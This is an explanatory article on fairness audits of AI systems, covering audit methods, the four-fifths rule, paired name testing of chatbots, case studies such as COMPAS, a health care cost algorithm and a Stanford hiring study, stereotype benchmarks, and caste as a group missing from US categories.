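# Auditing AI systems for fairness and the sociocultural knowledge that audits require

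## What a fairness audit is and how one is carried out

A fairness audit is a planned test of an AI system for social bias, a pattern in the system's outputs that disadvantages, demeans or misrepresents a social group. The auditor reports the result to the developer, a regulator or the public. Auditors have examined software that screens job applicants, estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, recognises faces or recommends medical care. Since chatbots came into wide use, auditors have also examined what language models write to and about different kinds of people.

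As part of a fairness audit, an auditor compares how often a system approves, say, men and women, and calculates whether chance could explain the gap. Before that, someone has to choose the groups, decide what would count as harming them and find a person fit to judge the outputs. Those choices depend on sociocultural knowledge, meaning knowledge of a community's history, language, symbols and institutions. Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge an audit needs and whether people who have experienced discrimination are the best source of it.

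Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, observed that people now use the word "audit" for almost any empirical study of an algorithm. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, proposed a stricter definition, under which an audit is an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, carried out for accountability. A company's own staff can audit its product under this definition if they work apart from the engineers who built it. The definition excludes a paper that measures bias in a toy model its authors trained for the purpose.

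### How an audit differs from related tests

In an impact assessment, the developer or buyer of a system tries to identify the harms it might cause, usually before release. These can include security flaws, privacy violations and effects on society at large, and much of the assessment is prediction. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of governance frameworks, describes algorithmic audits as having a narrower purpose, which is to look for discriminatory behaviour in a system's data, modelling and real-world outcomes.

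A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI models. In red teaming, testers try to provoke harmful or forbidden behaviour and change their tactics as they go. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes this distinction and adds that red teaming does not represent the population of users. A red team can therefore show that a chatbot will produce a slur when provoked, but not how often ordinary users would see one.

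*Audit Cards* (2025) uses "audit" to mean the whole formal process that an organisation carries out, which may include evaluations such as a benchmark or a red-teaming session. A benchmark score alone is not an audit, because an audit also includes a reason for choosing that test for that system and an account of what the score means for the people the system will affect.

### Who conducts audits

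Developers audit their own products, and some hire outside firms to do it. Regulators, university researchers, journalists, civil society groups and ordinary users also run audits. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts users and affected communities among the independent "third parties". User audits tend to begin by accident. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) describes people who notice something odd in everyday use, form a hunch about the cause and test it without any experimental design.

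Papers label these auditors differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls a firm that a company hires to check its product an "external" auditor and reserves "third-party" for auditors the company did not hire. Birhane and colleagues call the same firm "internal" because it has a contract with the company it audits. The contract matters more than the label because it usually gives the auditor access to the system, and the audited company often also chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors without a contract can choose their own questions, but they struggle to get the information they need, and companies sometimes retaliate against them.

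### Two kinds of harm

An AI system causes allocative harm when it leaves a group with less of something that matters, such as jobs, loans or care, and representational harm when it stereotypes, demeans or omits a group in what it writes or shows.

An auditor can often count allocative harms. Recording whether an applicant got an interview, for example, requires little knowledge of the applicant's community. Representational harm has no natural unit to count. Suppose a chatbot describes a Black lawyer as "articulate". Software that scores the tone of text will rate this as positive. A reader who knows how often white Americans have used that word to express surprise at a Black person's speech may find it condescending, and would want to check whether the chatbot also uses it for white lawyers.

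Counting still helps auditors assess portrayals, but they also have to decide what the count should be. If an image generator draws a hundred doctors, anyone can count how many look like women. The right number might be fifty, or it might match the share of women in the profession or the share in the user's country, depending on what the pictures are for and what the auditor thinks they should convey.

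A system can also show one of the two harms without the other. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) tested two language models with prompts that differed only in the user's identity. Both models gave advice to everyone, so a count of refusals would have found no difference, but the tone of the advice and the amount of hedging varied by identity. The study treats these differences as indicative only, because each comparison used thirty prompts. Someone would still have to judge whether the extra hedging is condescending, ordinary caution or insignificant.

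### The steps of an audit

Birhane and colleagues divide the audit process into four stages: discovering the harm, identifying the standard, analysing performance and communicating the result. In practice, an auditor makes a longer series of smaller choices.

The auditor begins with a system and a suspected harm. People can disagree even about what counts as the system. When the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face recognition software on members of Congress, the software wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had used a confidence threshold of 80%, when it recommended 99% for public safety work. The testers answered that 80% was the default setting. In Vecchione and colleagues' account, the case favours testing systems as people actually use them, but an auditor cannot determine from statistics which use to assume.

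The auditor next chooses which groups to compare. US employers who follow the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), keep hiring records by sex and by five racial and ethnic categories, one of which combines Pacific Islanders with all other Asians. A tool could reject Pacific Islanders, or members of a disadvantaged caste, at a very high rate without these records showing it. A significance test compares only the groups the auditor specifies, so someone has to know that another group exists and has reason to worry about unfair treatment.

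An auditor can test a system with real people's records or with invented cases. If the records are real, readers of the audit need to know whose they are. Vecchione and colleagues point to an outside audit of an assessment tool from the hiring company HireVue, which found no "bias" but gave no details of the dataset it used. Invented cases need some cue to the person's group, and the choice of cue can change the audit's result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent 14.8 million prompts to three language models and signalled race by first name, dialect, earlier conversation or an explicit label. They measured how each cue shifted the answers compared with a prompt that had no cue. The shifts for Black and white users were almost identical when the type of cue was the same (a correlation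 of about 0.98), but shifts for the same group were less alike across different types of cue (about 0.66). When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, it appeared to favour Black users under some cues and white users under others.

A fairness audit requires choosing a measure and a threshold for it. One common measure, demographic parity, is the difference between two groups' rates of a favourable outcome. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), a model passes if that difference lies between −τ and +τ, where τ is a tolerance that the body commissioning the audit chooses. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), a study of whether a physician's name sways a chatbot's recommendation, set its tolerance in advance at 1.5 percentage points. Setting the tolerance in advance stops an auditor from changing it to suit the result, but does not show that 1.5 points is the right figure.

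The form of the question also affects an audit's results. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found that asking a model to rank applications instead of rating them one at a time changed the results about as much as changing the applicants' names did. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) ran ten bias tests on ten leading models and found that the tests agreed no better than chance on which model was the most biased. Such disagreements reflect the problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure.

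The outputs must then be judged. A few lines of code can judge a yes-or-no answer or a number, but free text needs a human rater or a language model acting as one. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends using both software and people, with software counting adjectives and measuring length while experts in the field read a sample for subtler patterns. If two raters disagree about whether a sentence is insulting, a statistician can report how often they disagree, but deciding which of them to believe may depend on what each knows about the people described.

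The auditor also chooses who will receive the report, ideally before making the other choices, because it affects all of them. A company's lawyers may want to know whether the product clears a legal threshold, while residents whom the system has turned away may want to know which company is responsible and what they can demand. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, together with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and concluded that only some led to the intended accountability.

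### A hiring tool

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to decide who gets an interview. A hundred men and a hundred women apply, and the tool selects 60 of the men and 42 of the women.

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Here it is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70. (The demographic parity difference for the same figures is 0.42 − 0.60, or minus 18 percentage points.) Under the four-fifths rule, part of the EEOC's guidelines since 1978, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The tool's ratio is below that threshold, and it would have had to select 48 women to reach it.

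The rule has exceptions because the ratio doesn't account for the number of applicants. In the example, if the tool treated the sexes alike, a gap this wide would arise by chance about 1% of the time. With 50 applicants of each sex and the same selection rates, it would arise by chance about 7% of the time. If the tool selected six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio would be 0.67, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.83. Under the guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths may therefore not count when the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, while a smaller gap may count when it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. For example, if the tool selected 60% of 10,000 men and 54% of 10,000 women, the ratio would be 0.90, well above four-fifths, but 600 fewer women than men would get interviews. On these grounds, Ferrara (2026)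 argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that auditors should use proper hypothesis tests instead of comparing a single figure with a fixed threshold.

The ratio of 0.70 shows that women fared worse, but even a proper test would not show why, or whether the tool's criteria relate to the job. Under the EEOC guidelines, an employer may keep a procedure with adverse impact if it can validate the procedure by producing evidence that it relates to job performance. Suppose the tool marks down applicants for gaps in employment. An auditor who knows that women are more likely than men to take time off to look after children would examine that criterion and ask whether a two-year gap predicts job performance.

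The rule's legal standing in the United States has become uncertain. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact, meaning liability for unequal outcomes regardless of intent, are unconstitutional. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) pointed out that the opinion does not amend the underlying statute or abolish private and state-law claims. The EEOC meanwhile sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026. Auditors can keep computing the ratio whatever happens to the guidelines, and some must because New York City's hiring law requires it.

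### A chatbot and two names

An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot gives worse career advice to Black women can use paired testing. The auditor writes 200 questions, such as whether to ask for a raise this month, and sends each one twice, with the user named Emily in one version and Lakisha in the other. Since nothing else differs, the name must account for any systematic difference in the replies.

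It is hard to show that a difference is systematic, because language models often give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the yes-or-no advice differs in 24 of the 200 pairs. The auditor then sends the Emily version again and finds that 20 answers change. Most of the apparent effect of the name could therefore be noise, but the direction of the changes may still be informative. If 12 of the 24 went against Lakisha and 12 against Emily, there would be little to report, but a split of 18 to 6 would occur by chance only about two times in a hundred.

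Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, ran a paired audit of this kind on medical advice. They gave 24 configurations of 17 models the same pain cases, varying the patient's name or stated race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. They say they detected no difference in opioid decisions but did not prove that none exists, and in the smaller of their two studies they could not exclude gaps of around 20 percentage points. They advise auditors to use several names per group, since a single name may have associations of its own, and to report how often each model contradicts itself.

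So far the invented audit has needed only counting. Suppose the auditor also reads the full replies and finds that 31 of those to Lakisha recommend staying calm in the meeting, compared with 9 of those to Emily. Chance will not explain that difference, but the auditor cannot tell from the count alone whether it is a harm, since staying calm is sensible advice for anyone. A reader who knows the American stereotype of the angry Black woman will recognise the pattern immediately, but others may dismiss it as a quirk of style.

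*Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), an audit of chatbots that answer library patrons' questions, divides the work between a simple program and researchers. First, the program predicts a patron's sex or ethnicity from the wording of the chatbot's reply. If the predictions are no better than chance, the test has found no systematic difference in vocabulary. If they are better, the researchers examine the words the predictions relied on and decide whether they reflect bias or legitimate variation.

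Swapping names faces a deeper objection. Vecchione and colleagues cite Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument that a researcher cannot change a person's race or gender while keeping everything else about them the same. Being a Black woman in the United States affects where someone is likely to have studied, how she writes and how others treat her, but the Lakisha in the example differs from Emily only in name. Paired testing can therefore catch a system that reacts to names but may miss one that penalises these other differences.

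### Origins in civil rights work

Paired testing and the word "audit" came to AI research from the study of racial discrimination in the United States. In the 1940s and 1950s, before statutes protected civil rights, civic organisations and researchers worked together to document discrimination, hoping to persuade people to stop. One method was the community self-survey, in which residents organised the study and did the interviewing themselves, with training from researchers. The reason, according to a 1951 manual quoted by Vecchione and colleagues, was that "knowledge self-obtained seems more authentic than second-hand knowledge."

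In the 1970s the Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large tests of the housing market, again with community groups and local researchers. In these tests, real people went through the process of looking for a home. The results showed widespread discrimination against Black renters and buyers and influenced federal policy.

Such partnerships were expensive and did little for an academic career, and social scientists were coming to expect tighter statistical control. Many of them turned to correspondence studies, in which fictitious applicants apply by post or online. In the best known, from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with made-up résumés. Résumés with names such as Emily or Greg drew 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with names such as Lakisha or Jamal. A handful of researchers could now run an audit without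 volunteers, at a scale that had once required a network of them.

Algorithm auditors inherited social scientists' distance from the people concerned, and Vecchione and colleagues describe what was lost as a result. In earlier audits, community groups helped choose the questions and came away better informed and better organised. Live testers brought back stories as well as statistics, and a first-hand account of a landlord's lies could move people who would not be moved by a regression table. Social scientists accepted these losses in exchange for experimental control, but many algorithm audits lack that control too. They compare outcomes across existing groups without varying anything, which leaves room to argue about the cause.

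Some social scientists had begun to send each employer only one applicant and compare the totals, which shows discrimination in a market without identifying anyone who practises it. Cherry and Bendick, historians of the method, called this "villainy without villains". The newer algorithm audits have an advantage here because they usually examine a particular company's system, so a community that wants something changed knows whom to approach.

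## What statistical tests can and cannot show

A statistical test can show that a system treats two groups differently and that chance is an unlikely explanation. An audit arguably needs more than this, because every measure of fairness presupposes a choice of groups to compare, a target for the system to predict and a definition of harm. These choices depend on knowledge of society. The test cannot check them, so an auditor who makes them badly may measure the wrong thing, however precise the result.

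US courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The dispute over COMPAS was about how to define harm. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that it was fair because a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups.

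Both statements can be true at once. Suppose a tool rates 100 Black and 100 white defendants, and police later rearrest 50 of the Black defendants and 20 of the white ones. Police rearrest 40 of the 50 Black defendants the tool rated as high risk and 16 of the 20 white ones, so a high-risk rating is right 80% of the time for each group. But among the people police do not rearrest, the tool wrongly rated 10 of 50 Black defendants as high risk (20%), compared with 4 of 80 white defendants (5%). Among those police do rearrest, it wrongly rated 20% of each group as low risk (10 of 50 and 4 of 20).

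Researchers have proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, a tool like COMPAS cannot equalise all three of these figures across the groups: how often its high-risk ratings are right, how often it wrongly rates people as high risk, and how often it wrongly rates them as low risk. The proof does not show which figures to equalise. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that the choice is about values, and that presenting it as mathematics hides it from the people it affects most. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) suggests that a criminal court might care most about wrongful high-risk ratings, because those keep people locked up.

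### The health care cost algorithm

A wrong target can be harder to notice than a disputed definition. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments, and use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software automatically put patients forward for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

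The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that the people who needed the most care would cost the most. But at the same level of illness, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients, because of barriers to getting care and the way doctors and Black patients interacted. The software therefore underestimated Black patients' needs. At the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

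To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. Retraining the software made less difference. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in a version trained to predict cost, and 26.7% in one trained to predict chronic conditions.

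Two ordinary fairness tests would have missed the problem. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found the predictions about equally accurate for both races. At the median score, for example, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Comparing selection rates would have misled the auditor. Black patients accounted for 12% of the records but 17.7% of those selected, so the white selection rate was about 0.63 of the Black one, and by the four-fifths rule the software appeared to disadvantage white patients.

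Yet data analysis exposed the harm, which no single patient could have seen. A Black patient whom the software passed over would not have known her own score or the health of white patients with the same score. Even doctors barely corrected the error, though they knew their patients and had the final say on enrolment. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if enrolment had followed the scores without regard to race. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

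The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the company on a new target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The third premise is therefore true of any one test but not of testing in general. An auditor could discover that cost was the wrong target by checking predictions against illness, but not by checking them against costs. Someone had to think of running the illness test, and anyone who knew that Black Americans receive less care for the same illness had good reason to. Researchers had known this for at least two decades, so an auditor could have learned it from the literature.

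The second test also relies on assumptions. A chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so counting conditions may understate illness among people who see doctors less. The researchers also used laboratory results, which depend less on a doctor's judgement, but a patient still has to get the blood test.

### Construct validity

Jacobs and Wallach offer a general way to look for such errors. They borrow from the social sciences the idea of a construct, something nobody can observe directly, such as a patient's need for care or a teacher's effectiveness. Researchers have to infer it from things they can observe, and can then ask whether the resulting measure is reliable and valid.

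A reliable measure gives similar results when repeated, provided what it measures has not changed. Some US school districts rate teachers with "value-added" models, which infer a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 on one of these models one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

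Construct validity is harder to establish, and Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree. They divide it into seven aspects:

- Face validity: the results look plausible.
- Content validity: the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else.
- Convergent validity: the measure agrees with other measures of the same construct that researchers have already validated.
- Discriminant validity: the measure does not track something else that it should not.
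- Predictive validity: the measure predicts related facts that did not go into it.
- Hypothesis validity: the measure supports well-founded hypotheses about the construct.
- Consequential validity: using the measure has acceptable effects on the world.

COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, draws on criminological theories, but its developers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. That is a poor measure, however plausible it looks, because police sometimes arrest innocent people and many crimes lead to no arrest. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the tool will overstate that group's risk. An auditor who compares the scores with later arrests will not discover this, because the arrests are skewed in the same way.

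Agreement between tools can be falsely reassuring for the same reason. Jacobs and Wallach expect COMPAS scores to correlate with those of other tools that also rely on arrests. In health care, the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used risk algorithms, including the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, by how well they predicted cost. An algorithm could therefore score well while underestimating the needs of Black patients.

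Statistics can help with several of the seven aspects. An auditor can calculate how closely two measures agree, or whether a score predicts a blood test result. But an auditor needs to know something about policing to doubt arrest records, and has to find other evidence to compare them with.

### Abstraction traps

Selbst and colleagues trace many such mistakes to abstraction, the habit of treating a program as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. Abstraction makes software easier to build and reuse, but they argue that applying it to fairness leads engineers into five traps.

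In the framing trap, the engineer leaves out part of the system that determines the outcome. The developer of a court risk tool might guarantee that racial disparities will stay below some limit at the recommended thresholds. If judges follow the recommendations only sometimes, or override them more often for one group, the guarantee may be worthless.

The portability trap is to assume that what worked in one place will work in another. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had developed for West Africa. The equipment failed because the engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how people paid for electricity.

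The formalism trap is treating a mathematical definition as the whole of a social concept. Computer scientists have turned the four-fifths rule into a formal measure of bias, but under US law a low ratio is only the start of the inquiry. Even if the employer shows that the test is job-related, the applicant can try to show that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well. Selbst and colleagues quote the sociologist and legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who holds that understanding discrimination requires "situated cultural knowledge" of a society's categories.

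In the ripple effect trap, designers overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it. When two otherwise identical hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used the machines in an existing struggle over who could run them and interpret the results. The solutionism trap, the last of the five, is assuming that the answer must involve technology. Courts use risk scores to predict which defendants will miss a hearing. If people miss hearings mainly because they are poor, help with transport might achieve more than a better score.

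The generators and scanners are analogies, so they do not show how often fairness tools fail in these ways. More data can help an auditor avoid some traps. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, avoided the framing trap by checking which patients doctors enrolled as well as which ones the software recommended. But no dataset can settle whether a court should use risk scores at all.

### The Stanford hiring study

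An auditor can compare the right groups on the right outcome and still miss discrimination by averaging over too many decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, found this problem in a tool from the hiring company pymetrics. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, the company trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random players. The model then recommends some applicants, and an employer with thousands of applications is unlikely to look further at the rest.

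The researchers obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had also pooled the data and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US employment law.

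Pooling results across job types can hide discrimination. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) gives an illustration from Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study. A model could over-select a group for warehouse jobs and under-select it for finance jobs, making the averages look balanced. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each kind of job. The tool recommends 70 Black and 50 white applicants for the warehouse, and 30 Black and 50 white applicants for finance. Each group receives 100 recommendations from 200 applications, so the ratio of Black to white selection rates is 1.00 overall, but it is 0.60 in finance.

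The EEOC's guidelines apply to each job separately, so the researchers repeated the calculation position by position. They required a ratio below 0.80 and a statistically significant difference, and left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
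| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Further applications the models would have recommended at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, says that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions. The 26% is the share of applications, not applicants, and Dunham's report repeats the error.

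The results also varied by role. Across eight positions in architecture and engineering, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.65, and in sales it was 0.94. In management jobs it was 0.87 overall, but about one position in seven had adverse impact on Black applicants.

The study supports the second premise, but it required fairly modest knowledge. The researchers had to know that employers hire for one job at a time and that US guidelines also treat each job separately. They did not need to have experienced discrimination themselves.

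An auditor cannot avoid this simply by testing every possible subdivision. Checking ten combinations of sex and race in each of 1,746 positions would require about 17,000 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, more than 800 would produce false alarms even if the tool treated everyone alike. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran, which reduced the number of positions where they found adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82. Small groups also drop out of the analysis when an auditor divides the data this finely, and further division cannot reveal a group that is missing from the records.

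Another of the study's findings counts against the first premise because its measure requires no choice of groups. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. The models rejected 42% of applications on average, so if four models decided independently, about 3% of people would be rejected by all four (0.42 to the fourth power). The researchers' baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also below the observed figure however many applications people made. The same calculation fit the results of an earlier experiment well, one that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. An auditor can therefore detect that a tool repeatedly shuts out the same people without deciding in advance who they are, but still has to judge whether this is a harm.

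The findings come from one vendor with an unusual game-based method. Almost 60% of applicants had no race on record, so the study probably undercounted adverse impact. The researchers could not measure how good the applicants were or whether the models predicted job performance, so they could not say whether any employer broke the law. They also do not yet know why the tools are biased, according to Stanford University (2026).

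### Stereotype benchmarks

Stereotyping, unlike a hiring recommendation, is a disputed idea that researchers have to turn into test items before they can measure it. One common design gives a language model two versions of a sentence, one more stereotypical than the other, and records which version the model assigns a higher probability. The benchmark StereoSet adds a third, meaningless version to distinguish a bias toward stereotypes from poor language ability. According to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), StereoSet contains 16,995 items built from 321 terms, of which 149 concern race, 120 professions, 40 gender and 12 religion.

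Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined four benchmarks, StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender, as measures of stereotyping. They concluded that the benchmarks often leave unclear what they measure and rely on ambiguous or unstated assumptions about stereotyping. Suppose an item contrasts "The Dutch man cycled to work" with "The Peruvian man cycled to work". A model that rates the first as more likely may only have learned that Dutch people often cycle, and it is unclear whom this would harm.

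*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) reports a test in which crowdworkers checked samples from that benchmark and from the comparable half of StereoSet. They confirmed 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items and 62% of the StereoSet items. However, the paper was comparing its own benchmark with a rival, and CrowS-Pairs was itself criticized a year later despite its higher rate. Crowdworkers can agree that a sentence contains a stereotype even if the benchmark's developers have not decided what they mean by one.

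Researchers have since repaired some of these flaws, but the old benchmarks remain in use. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) uses StereoSet to measure whether reducing one bias worsens others, and calls it "uniquely suited" to the purpose. *StereoDetect* (2025) reports many pitfalls in StereoSet and uses a modified version of part of it.

*AfriStereo* (2025) addresses a different gap by testing models on African stereotypes. Nine of the eleven models it tested showed a significant preference for the stereotypes, and newer models did no better than older ones. An auditor who used only American stereotypes could have missed this. But a benchmark with better local content can still be limited to one kind of task. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) finds this limitation in three generations of bias tests, from word associations to sentence completion and open-ended writing.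 A model that avoids a stereotype when completing a sentence may still rely on it when answering a question.

*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* found that ten bias tests agreed no better than chance on which model was most biased, which suggests that the problem persisted in 2026. If the tests are all supposed to measure the same thing, they lack what Jacobs and Wallach call convergent validity. If they measure different things, the disagreement is unsurprising, but a developer cannot use a good score on one test to claim that a model is unbiased in general.

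### The charge of "theater"

A flawed audit can itself do harm if people trust the result. *Fairness Audits as Theater* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) argues that audits deliver "legitimacy without justice". The company usually hires the auditor, who has a reason to choose measures that the product will pass. The auditor tests the algorithm apart from the setting where people use it. The company does not have to act on the report, but can cite it against critics and in court. The essay concludes that better measures will not solve this, and that affected communities need a share of the power over these systems.

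One of the essay's main examples is unreliable. It appears to describe the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, but the essay gives the remedy as removing race from the data. The algorithm had never used race, and the manufacturer and researchers worked on changing the target it predicted.

In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) criticize what they call "bias laundering": an institution makes a political choice about what to predict, an auditor checks only how well the system predicts it, and the choice is then presented to the public with the authority of an audit. They want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains and who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. But they also call technical auditing "indispensable" because regulators need evidence of discrimination.

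The best reply to the charge of theatre is that other people can check a number and use it. The pymetrics researchers had published results based on a known rule, so Bommasani and colleagues could apply the same rule to each position and show what pooling had hidden. Because the models always give the same score to the same gameplay, the researchers could also ask pymetrics to run 939 past applicants through 495 models, including those for jobs they had never applied for. The health care manufacturer could repeat an outside team's analysis and then measure how much of the bias a new target removed. In US employment law, evidence of adverse impact can be enough for a regulator to open an investigation, and an audit's figures can provide that evidence. Drawing on his own study, Obermeyer said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that he hoped developers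 would run basic audits before a product "touches a real patient".

This reply works only if outsiders can get the records. The hospital's data let Obermeyer and colleagues see the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and what later happened to the patients. In the hiring study, pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily, under an agreement that did not let the company edit or veto the research. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data, and recommend that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

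## Knowing which groups and histories to test for

An auditor with a company's full records still has to know which groups to compare, and those groups vary from place to place. An American auditor will usually begin with race and sex, but in India an audit that ignored caste could miss one of the country's main forms of discrimination.

Caste is a hereditary ranking of social groups whose members mostly marry within their own group. The classical scheme has four tiers: Brahmins (priests and teachers), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (labourers). Dalits, once called "untouchables", fall below all four, as do Adivasis, the indigenous peoples of South Asia. India has outlawed untouchability and sets quotas for disadvantaged groups, but caste still affects people's education, work and choice of spouse. Caste bias is hard to audit because few datasets record caste,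 and people infer it from signs that an outsider may not notice.

### A group missing from the records

Suppose a US employer's hiring tool selects 50 of the 100 applicants who ticked "Asian" on the form, and 60% of the most selected group. The impact ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.60 = 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. But 75 of the 100 come from dominant castes and 25 are Dalits. The tool selected 45 of the dominant-caste applicants (60%) and 5 of the Dalits (20%), a ratio of 0.33. If it treated the castes alike, a gap this wide would arise by chance about one time in a thousand. The dominant-caste applicants were selected at the same rate as the most selected group, so the Dalits account for the entire shortfall.

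To look for caste bias, an auditor would need to know that caste divides many of the people a form would classify as Asian, and that it persists among emigrants. The auditor would also need to know how a tool could infer caste without a field for it, for example from a surname, home district, college or mention of affirmative action. To measure the bias, the auditor could ask applicants to state their caste in a voluntary survey, or run a paired test that varies only the surname. The paired test requires someone who knows which surnames a reader from the relevant region would take to be Dalit.

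An auditor who had never heard of caste might stumble on the pattern by calculating a selection rate for every surname. But most surnames would have only one or two applicants, and someone would still have to recognise what the surnames of rejected applicants had in common.

### Why US categories do not transfer

In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) argued early on that American fairness categories do not transfer. They interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised communities in India. One interviewee, a legal researcher, said that "white tech workers do not understand caste to spot and mitigate obvious harms". The paper argued that fairness research had taken its groups, legal concepts and trust in data from the West, and found that only one of the 138 papers at a leading fairness conference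 in 2019 and 2020 engaged substantially with a non-Western setting.

The interviews produced a list of proxies, the signs from which people or software can infer someone's group:

| Proxy | What it can indicate in India | What an auditor needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | Caste, religion, ethnicity or class | Slums and expensive houses often share a postcode |
| Occupation | Caste, gender or religion | Some trades, such as butchery, traditionally belong to particular groups |
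| Spending | Religion, caste or ethnicity | Buying beef or pork can be revealing |
| Skin tone | Caste, ethnicity or class | The link is weaker than the one between skin tone and race in the West |
| Distance travelled | Gender or disability | Women travel shorter distances for reasons of safety and cost |

A proxy's meaning can also vary within India. One computer scientist told Sambasivan and colleagues that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai, but that a villager who owns one may be the richest person in the village. Another interviewee pointed out that members of the Hijra community, a marginalised group of transgender and intersex people, often share a home. A model built on the assumption that households are families may classify them as fraudulent.

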